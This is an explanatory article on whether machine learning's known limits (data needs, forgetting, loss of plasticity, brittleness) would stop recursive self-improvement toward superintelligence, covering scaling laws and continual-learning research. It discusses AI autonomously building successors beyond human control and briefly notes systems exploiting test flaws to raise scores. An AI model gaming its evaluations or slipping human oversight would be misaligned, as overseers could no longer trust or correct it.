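# Unsolved limitations of machine learning and the prospect of self-improving superintelligence

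## What would a learning system need in order to improve itself into superintelligence?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Such systems are adaptive because new data can change their behaviour. The best-known current examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers repeatedly report that these models need very large amounts of data, retain little from experience once training ends, carry over poorly from one user to another, and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

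In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including their ability to make further improvements. Some researchers and company leaders expect this to lead to superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in almost all intellectual work. Whether machine learning's known weaknesses would prevent this depends on what the process requires.

### How developers make and use a current model

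A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces (tokens) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Numbers called weights determine its behaviour, and a large model has many billions of them.

Developers begin with pre-training, the broadest stage. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of web pages, books and program code, and a training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of comparisons, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because all of these help with prediction.

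A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data such as well-written answers to requests, corrects much of that. Reinforcement learning then trains the model through reward instead of imitation. The model makes many attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The evaluator can be a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits some of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a variant in which a program checks each answer automatically.

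After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, even during conversations with users. The model can still adapt to its current input, which is called in-context learning. Given three examples of an invented date format, it will usually write a fourth date correctly, but it loses this skill once the examples are no longer in the input. Developers extend this ability with external memory, which consists of files or databases from which software copies notes into later inputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by acting and observing the outcome. The survey orders the possible changes by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the episode, the rarer weight updates that some systems make during use last for a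 session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. An agent can therefore get better at a job for months while its underlying model stays the same.

### Good's argument and Vinge's singularity

In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that machines might take over the work of designing machines. The passage, which Salvaggio quotes, breaks down as follows:

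1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a line that *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) repeats.

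The first two premises establish that the machine would be better than people at designing machines, but not that it could design one better than itself, still less that it could keep doing so quickly. Rapid improvement can continue only if finding the next improvement doesn't get harder faster than the designers get better. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later dispute is about whether that certainty is justified. His argument allows for many kinds of designer. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it concerns a feedback process in technology and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI agents, people, automated evaluators and data centres could form the loop together, as long as the output of each cycle increases the capacity for the next.

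The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the outcome its popular name, the "singularity", in 1993. *Beyond Superintelligence*, a trade article on the idea's history, gives the same date. Vinge borrowed the term from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which the equations stop giving usable answers. He added to Good's argument that if minds greater than human ones drive progress, people lose any basis for predicting what comes next.

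*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, explains a second, stricter sense of the word "singularity". Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate (dx/dt = kx), so every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with x. In the simplest case, dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985. Nothing physical reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that, though they say it is unknown where the bend would come for AI research. They also note that people now use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off, whether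 or not it fits the mathematical definition. Current claims that a singularity is near need only this looser sense.

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with large organisations of people, which is a higher bar than Good's comparison with any one person. The difference matters here because large organisations build today's models, and a machine could outperform every individual researcher at a laboratory but still be less capable than the laboratory as a whole.

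### Three things that go by one name

AI companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement means, and the term has at least three different meanings. Some companies count any contribution by AI to building models, while others reserve the term for AI that builds them fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

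The most modest kind is AI that assists human researchers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in the same Los Angeles Times article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, which is also assistance of this kind because people still set the direction.

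The next kind is bounded improvement, in which a system gets better against a fixed test that it does not control. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually well-controlled case. A language model wrote control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, ran them on practice layouts of a cluttered table, read the record of what went wrong, and revised them. The researchers drew the layouts for the final test only after freezing the program. Four of the seven tasks yielded programs that passed, and the other three yielded none in 18 campaigns. Revising the previous version beat rewriting from scratch in all eight controlled comparisons, although the score was only five to three once the researchers allowed for picking the best of several attempts. Something therefore accumulated from version to version, but five of the seven successful programs came from a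 first draft that already met the targets. The model itself did not improve, since its weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis stayed the same throughout.

The third thing is open-ended improvement with no human in the loop. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Chen and colleagues add the condition that the system also changes its own criteria for improvement, so no fixed outside standard anchors the process. A loop that ran without people but was still judged by a fixed test would be autonomous but bounded. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe bounded improvement with a person auditing the results, though Chen and colleagues caution that they can see only the work that the leading laboratories publish.

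*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that researchers in China posted on 10 September 2026 without peer review, describes five levels of AI self-improvement. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels find their own weaknesses, decide how to address them, and eventually improve the way they improve. Bai and colleagues describe what is very probably the same scheme, which they credit to Duan and colleagues. They say the first three levels cover carrying out improvements, choosing a strategy and acquiring experience, and the fifth covers improving the improver; they do not name the fourth. They place their robot loop on the first three levels and do not claim that it reaches the fifth, so a bounded loop can reach quite far up the scale. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford,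 told Live Science that the levels describe a gradual handover and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

Good's argument requires the fifth level to occur repeatedly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that requirement to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as a growing capacity to improve, rather than growing skill at some task. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes it measurable by requiring that, over several generations, each successor achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. A series of ever better models would fail that criterion if each took more effort to produce than the last.

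### The loop, step by step

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides self-improvement into four steps: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it, and incorporating it if it passes. Its example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent identifies the habit, drafts a standing instruction to run tests first, and, if the instruction survives evaluation, stores it for all later work. A reminder that applied only to the current patch would not count, because the next cycle would start from the same place. Building a new model adds two steps, for a total of six: obtaining data and computing power, and running the experiment. These take substantial resources for a new model but almost none in the coding example.

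To improve itself, a system needs to find its own weaknesses. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, varies how much of this step the system must do. In one setting the system gets a specific target, in another only a broad area of capability, and in the most open one not even a direction. Brittleness, meaning large failures from small or unfamiliar changes, limits the system's ability to do this. A system that does not notice when a situation is unfamiliar will overlook the faults it has there.

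*Proposing a change.* Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that some people think language models match past patterns and are poorly suited to conceptual leaps, while others think the models contain enough human ideas to prototype and test systems quite unlike themselves. The problem of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use, underlies this disagreement, because a really new design is outside the training data more or less by definition.

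Machine learning needs large amounts of data, so a system improving itself would have to obtain more of it, as well as more compute. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* observes that finding new training data is a specialist job, and that it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Models can generate training text, but repeatedly training on earlier models' output risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. For compute, the system would depend on chips and electricity from an economy that people still run.

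*Running the experiment.* A training run can last weeks, and many small, unfamiliar things go wrong in that time. Brittleness therefore does the most harm when nobody is monitoring the run.

A learning system would need to judge whether its changes to itself are improvements, but current systems are weak at judging their own output. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the purest version of self-improvement, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Nobody can supply such proofs for a language model, so working systems rely on tests, and a system can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line because it too often did not work.

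A self-improving system would need to retain what it learns. If its weights are fixed, it can keep a finding in external memory, in code, or in the next model's training data. Adding the finding to the existing weights requires continual learning, which means acquiring new skills over time while keeping the old ones. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes updates that carry over into later tasks from changes to the procedure that generates and accepts future updates, and only the latter can speed up the self-improvement loop itself.

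Poor cross-user transfer means that a system trained on some people works badly for people it has not seen. It has no obvious place among the six, because the loop's main user is the laboratory. It could still arise at the judging step if developers measure "better" on one group and then release the model to another.

### Does a limitation stop the loop, slow it, or narrow its results?

One test for every limitation is to ask what would happen to the self-improvement loop if that limitation never eased. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers three quantities for thinking about this: the gain that better AI brings to further research, the rate at which frontier research gets harder, and the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research.

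A simplified example shows why the size of each improvement needs separating from the delay between improvements. Suppose an improvement worth one unit makes possible a next improvement worth r units. If r is 0.5, the series runs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, adds up to two units, and dies out. If r is 1.1, each step is larger than the last, and the eleventh is about 2.6 times the first. The delay affects only how long this takes. Those ten cycles take two and a half years at three months each, or thirty years at three years each.

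A limitation stops the loop if it makes some step impossible or holds r below one. AI would still be useful to researchers, but progress would continue to depend on human input. A limitation slows the loop if r stays above one but each cycle takes longer or costs more. Because r falls as further improvements get harder to make, a limitation that only slows the loop today could stop it later.

Needing people does not necessarily stop a system from improving itself. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a loop can pass on most of its gain even with substantial human participation, as long as people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that recursive self-improvement is impossible unless a system can also enhance its own training and hardware and test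 the result exhaustively in real-world settings. His objection is strong against a machine that does everything alone, but Good's argument also allows a mixed loop of machines, people and factories. The objection shows that such a loop would face a long delay, and whether the delay would stop self-improvement depends on how much improvement software can deliver on existing chips.

Finally, a limitation might not stop the self-improvement loop, but only narrow where the resulting models are useful. Salvaggio argues that gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as code, do not imply gains in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. If AI research consists mostly of checkable tasks, the loop could run anyway and produce a superb AI researcher that is still mediocre with patients or legal clients. That would not be superintelligence on the definition above, at least at first.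 But connecting models to the real world and getting them to adapt to their results there is itself a research problem. Zittrain gives it as an example of a change that could produce a better model, which could in turn produce its own successor. If the AI researcher solved this problem, the limitation would no longer apply.

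## How much data does machine learning need, and can the supply keep up?

Of machine learning's known weaknesses, the need for large amounts of data is the easiest to measure. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a formula to the results. They call such a formula a scaling law. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its nickname, the Chinchilla law, from the model in that paper:

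L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A and B scale the penalties for a small model and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

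### What more data buys

Multiplying the data by m divides the data term, B/D^b, by m^b, so halving the term takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues put b at 0.28, which means halving the term takes about 12 times as much data, and halving it twice takes about 144 times as much. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from the charts in Hoffmann's paper and estimated b at 0.37, which lowers the factor for one halving to about 6.5. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyzed the same 245 training runs and got figures that also imply 0.37, but found that the formula fits the runs rather poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods.

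The exponent is still uncertain, because newer fits on other data give different values. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports 0.435 for models of up to 600 million weights, so halving the term would take about 5 times the data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports 0.24 on one collection of training runs and 0.31 on another, which would require about 18 and 9 times the data. Some of this spread comes from E, the permanent floor. A fit that puts more of the loss into E leaves a smaller remainder, which then appears to shrink faster.

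The formula also adds the two penalties, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues checked this against hundreds of runs and found that increasing model size and data together helps more than the formula predicts. They instead raise the sum to a power k, which they estimate at between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, this cut the error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the other collection it made little difference (2.5% to 2.3%). For a very large model, the exponent on data in their version becomes b times k, or only about 0.16 to 0.20. Halving the loss that more data can still remove would then take between 35 and 75 times as much data. These factors aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the version with k has a lower floor and so more loss to remove. But in all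 the fits, each further gain from data takes several times more data than the last.

### Comparison with a child

Children learn to talk from far less language than this. In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which limits entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Commercial models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Among models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek's V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, according to the companies. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so these models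 trained on roughly 110,000 and 270,000 times as many words as the larger BabyLM limit.

The ratio overstates how inefficiently machines learn, because Qwen3 also learned programming, medicine and dozens of languages, which no child does. The contest mainly tests grammar. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 round, combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words, and the organisers found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Researchers can therefore train a model to a fair command of grammar on the number of words a child encounters, partly by using more computing power, but they have not shown that the same amount of text could produce a competent programmer.

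A common objection is that words are only part of what children receive. They also see, touch and act, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. Sight cannot be essential for learning language, since children born blind also learn to speak fluently. The point about evolution is stronger. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) observes that when a model gets a realistic amount of child-level input, what it learns depends mostly on its built-in bias (its architecture, its starting weights and the algorithm that adjusts them). The BabyLM texts are also an imperfect test. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first round's material was plausible input for a child. The rest included Wikipedia.

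Even if evolved biases explain the gap, it would not have to be permanent. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only some of that concerns the brain, so any head start it gives must be fairly compact. A much more efficient way of learning therefore exists, and researchers, or AI systems doing research, might find one like it.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for quality and some repeated use. Epoch expected developers to use up this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

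A rough calculation gives a similar date. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and a fourfold yearly increase in the compute that developers use for pre-training. Under the Chinchilla paper's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, data needs grow with the square root of compute, so they double every year. Three doublings from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 give 288 trillion in 2028. Even the whole stock is only about eight times what Qwen3 used. That would be enough to halve the data term with Epoch's exponent, but not with the original one.

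The best training text may already be in short supply. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that frontier training budgets exceed the supply of unique high-quality internet text. This is compatible with Epoch's range, which covers a much wider pool. Training can continue after fresh text runs out, but developers with more compute have to use it on something else.

### Getting more out of the same text

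The simplest option is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 in which up to four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as fresh data, after which the gains fell off quickly. With too many passes the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Kim and colleagues asked how far one could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. The usual recipe, with the number of passes and the model size tuned, reached a loss of 3.75 before overfitting set in. They then made three changes:

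- They strengthened weight decay, a steady pull on the weights towards zero that discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models now kept improving, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large one.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Different models pick up different patterns in the same text.
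- They combined the two, with ever more models of ever larger size, for an estimated limit of 3.17.

The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that limit. This figure depends on two successive extrapolations to infinity, but a real ensemble of five models still reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Models with lower losses also did better on three standard question-answering tests, where the best ensemble beat the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by 9% on average.

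Kim and colleagues' most striking result is in mathematics, where they report a 17.5-fold saving in data. An ensemble built on an existing model did better with 4 billion tokens of extra training than the same model did with 73 billion tokens and the standard settings. Some of that saving reflects poor settings in the comparison. Using smaller batches alone raised the average score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the final score was 40.6%.

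Later work has added smaller savings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens from the model during part of its training. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model rephrase each document up to 32 times, for a 1.48-fold saving, and got a 1.80-fold saving by inserting machine-written explanations into the originals. But the model that did the writing had trained on far more text than the experiment allowed, so some of the saving probably comes from that extra text. In *q0* (2026), a baseline trained on 100 million tokens matches a reference recipe trained on a billion, but multiples like this depend heavily on how well the reference handles scarce data.

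Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that getting the most out of repeated text can make training much slower. A batch is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Developers like large batches because they can spread the work over many chips. But when a model of 1.5 billion weights reread the same billion tokens, batches of 64 text sequences worked better than the conventional 512, probably because the noisier adjustments make memorising harder. The best number of passes rose from 8 to 20, and then to 32 with further changes such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass. Small batches require many more adjustments, which have to happen one after another. Min estimates that a model of 70 billion weights with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Since nobody would train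 for that long, developers would use bigger batches and accept a somewhat worse model, getting only part of the benefit.

Researchers still disagree about whether such savings hold at the scale of current models. The 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues covered 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and loss fell with data at nearly the same rate under all the recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that pattern continues, a better recipe will reduce the data needed by the same factor at any scale, but it won't make loss fall faster as data grows. A fivefold saving would give a one-time reduction of about a third in the part of the loss that depends on data, and halving that part would take a 19-fold saving.

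Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one, and found a limit to what repetition can add. By their formula, endless repetition for a model of 600 million weights is worth about four extra datasets, if the model starts with 20 tokens per weight. For 70 billion weights the formula gives only 0.6 of an extra dataset, but that model would be over 100 times larger than any they trained. The limit may also depend partly on their training recipe, because they used batches of 512 throughout, the size that Min found to be bad for repetition, and didn't use ensembles. None of the experiments on either side used a model much above 1.5 billion weights, so both sides are extrapolating a long way.

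### The data cost of reinforcement learning

Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning often provides a single verdict at the end of a long attempt. A model may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning and code before a test reports a pass or a fail. If the chance of a pass is p, the average information in that report, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

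A pass/fail report carries at most 1 bit, when passes and fails are equally likely. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the report carries only about 0.08 bits, because a fail was almost certain. Ordinary text carries much more information. A loss of 3.43, as in the experiments above, amounts to about 5 bits per token, so ten thousand tokens would carry about 50,000 bits.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued from this difference in 2025 that the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can gain from an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The problem grows as tasks get longer, since even a week of work may end in a single pass or fail. Ord expected progress by this route to become extremely expensive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes Ord's estimate that an improvement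 comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

Ord's bound on information is sound, but it doesn't determine how much ability a model gains from each bit, because some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in text concerns matters such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while a passed test bears directly on the skill the developers want. Developers can also keep p away from zero by picking tasks of suitable difficulty, by rewarding intermediate steps, or by having the model imitate good examples first. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games before it began to improve by playing. The million-fold estimate is also weak evidence, because Ord pieced it together from a few published charts of OpenAI's models. Patel, who is sympathetic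 to the estimate, says there is no well-fitted public trend for this kind of training. Reinforcement learning has also produced real gains in coding and mathematics, as Salvaggio noted.

The model produces its own attempts, which takes compute but no human text. People have to supply the tasks and the evaluators. Developers package these as training environments, for instance a copy of an online shop with a list of purchases to make and a program that checks the resulting orders. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars go to people with doctorates, physicians and other experts for questions and worked answers. AI companies rarely disclose what they pay, but The Information reported in September 2025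 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Millidge takes this spending as a sign that the models lack the core of learning that a general intelligence would need. But the spending could also make economic sense, because a model learns a skill once for all its copies. A person may learn Excel from a few examples, but every employee has to learn it separately. An expensive environment pays off when millions of users need the skill, but not when only one laboratory does. Patel's larger argument is that most jobs consist of skills needed in so few places, which people learn at work.

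### Would a lasting need for data stop self-improvement?

If reading more human text were the only way to improve a model, the self-improvement loop would stop. Each halving of the data term takes several times more text, but the stock of text grows by only 3% a year, so each improvement would lead to a smaller one, and r would be below 1. But AI research has other sources of data. An AI system can measure whether a program runs faster or a small model reaches a lower loss, and it can make as many attempts as its compute allows.

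Patel doubts that this gets around the problem. Some people who expect rapid take-off argue that developers can train a superhuman AI researcher with today's inefficient methods, and that copies of it will then discover how to learn efficiently. He calls this "super implausible", because the automated researcher would lack the basic learning abilities of a child. His objection would be strong if inventing a better learning algorithm required learning like a child, but the experiments on scarce data suggest that at least some of the work doesn't. Those experiments consisted of changing a setting, training a small model and comparing losses, and few research problems have a clearer score or need fewer resources to test. Data efficiency may well be one of the first parts of AI research that AI systems can do alone.

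What they would find is less certain. The data savings so far are modest multiples, and combined they fall far short of the factor of 100,000 or more between the data current models use and what a child uses. If a self-improvement loop produced only more savings of this kind, they could run out, and the need for data would then help stop the loop after all.

In the meantime, the need for data lengthens the delay between one round of self-improvement and the next. Experts take time to build environments for each new kind of research task, and long tasks produce few graded results per month. Training repeatedly on scarce text in small batches is also slow, and more chips can only partly speed it up.

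The need for data also limits the range of tasks that machine learning does well, and the evidence is strongest on this point. Outside software, developers often lack both training examples and automatic tests. In robotics, Patel says, a person can learn to operate existing hardware by remote control with very little practice, but developers have to collect recordings from a thousand different homes to teach a machine to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

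## Can a trained model keep learning while it works?

Patel points out that people learn rare skills on the job. Developers could try to let a language model do the same by continuing to train it on material from its use, since nothing in the mathematics requires its weights to stay fixed after training. But training on new material tends to damage what a model has already learned, and very long training can make it worse at learning anything.

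### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a neural network that learns one task and then another can lose the first almost completely. A model with only two weights is enough to see why. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose task A is to turn the input (1, 0) into 1, and task B is to turn (1, 1) into 0. The weights (1, 0) solve A, but on B they give 1 instead of 0. Training on B alone adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1, so the weights fall at the same rate, from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), where the output for B reaches 0 and training stops. The model now outputs 0.5 on task A instead of 1.

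The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. But any two weights that add up to zero fit B's data equally well, and gradient training stops at the nearest such pair, even if it doesn't solve A. In a large language model, most weights contribute to many abilities, so training on something new changes weights that older abilities depend on.

### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can lose the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on a long series of small image tasks, such as telling stop signs from school buses. Each task used a new pair of categories, and the tasks didn't get harder over time. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which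 has no hidden layers.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but it fell behind after 40 categories, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million training steps before its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

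Many units in these networks had become almost inactive, and the weights had often grown large. Weight decay helped in many cases. The best remedy was to keep resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, a method that Dohare and colleagues call continual backpropagation. The problem therefore isn't inherent in neural networks, but the experiments used small networks on tasks involving images and simulated robots.

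In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 rounds. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it improved. The smallest models began learning Vietnamese more slowly after the first round, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed together, as in ordinary pre-training, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

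The onset came later in larger models, but less than in proportion to their size. The fitted formula predicts it at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model of a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one of 7 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model of 8 billion weights on about 36 trillion tokens, four times the prediction for 7 billion weights, and it still learns new tasks in the experiments described below. Passing the predicted onset evidently makes learning somewhat less efficient but doesn't end it. For a model of 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, more than Qwen3's training set, though such a model would be over 200 times larger than any in the experiment. Loss of plasticity may therefore matter little in a single training run at the frontier, but it would matter more if developers kept training the same model for years.

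*FIRE* (2026) reports that in continued pre-training of a language model, resetting the whole network did worse than carrying on with the damaged model, because the reset erased everything the model had learned.

### Updating the weights without losing old skills

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the two-weight model trains on A and B together, task A keeps pushing w₁ back towards 1, and the weights settle at (1, −1). The model retains whatever the stored examples cover. The drawbacks are that somebody has to keep the old data and every update takes longer. Researchers have invented more elaborate methods, but *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) finds that in image classification many of them take much more time and computer memory to train and perform little or no better than plain replay.

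Another approach penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains that it slows updates to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, w₂ plays no part in task A because its input in that task is zero. Penalising changes only to w₁ therefore leaves w₂ free to fall to −1, and the model solves both tasks without retraining on A. In real networks, weights rarely divide so neatly between tasks. A weight's importance can only be estimated, nearly every weight matters a little to some task, and the penalties leave less room for learning as tasks accumulate.

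Such methods can already be worth using in a narrow system. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The machines produce too much sensor data to keep all of it, so full retraining is often impractical. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. However, a general language model has far more abilities to lose than a maintenance model, which makes only one kind of prediction.

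Sparse memory fine-tuning takes selective change further. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) uses a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which each input activates only a few. To teach the model a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the fact activates strongly and that pre-training text seldom used, which corresponds to changing w₂ and leaving w₁ alone. On NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's score dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, but by only 11% after sparse updates that taught it just as much. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to existing models and also finds little forgetting, although how much new learning is lost in exchange varies with the task. Both papers test question answering, which is mostly about facts, so they don't show that a model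 could learn a complicated skill this way.

Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while the adapter is active, it can interfere with old abilities much as fine-tuning does. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, LoRA lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 71%.

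Training an adapter normally takes a while, but in February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a faster way to produce one. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to read a document and output an adapter for it, using 20 million texts, each with five questions and answers. The slow training happens in advance, so the hypernetwork can process a new document in under a second. The language model then answers questions about the document without having it in its input. An agent that reads thousands of documents would accumulate thousands of adapters and need some way to choose between them. It could merge them, but *Latent Merger* (2026), which studies such merging, notes that a single adapter of fixed size can become a bottleneck as the number of documents grows.

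Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it processes its input. The training task comes from the input itself, and is typically to predict some parts of it from others. This lets the model absorb a long text without keeping every word available, but many such systems discard the changes before the next input. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and runs a small memory module beside it, which updates its own weights when something surprising appears. A later Google project, Nested Learning, divides a model into layers that change quickly and layers that change slowly. Its test model, Hope, had at most 1.3 billion weights. In Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method probably just makes the model forget a little less.

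### When notes are enough, and when the weights have to change

The alternative is to leave the weights fixed and store lessons as notes in external memory, which avoids overwriting old skills. But the input has a maximum length, every extra token takes computing power, and the software has to find the right note. The model also has to work out what a note implies every time it reads it.

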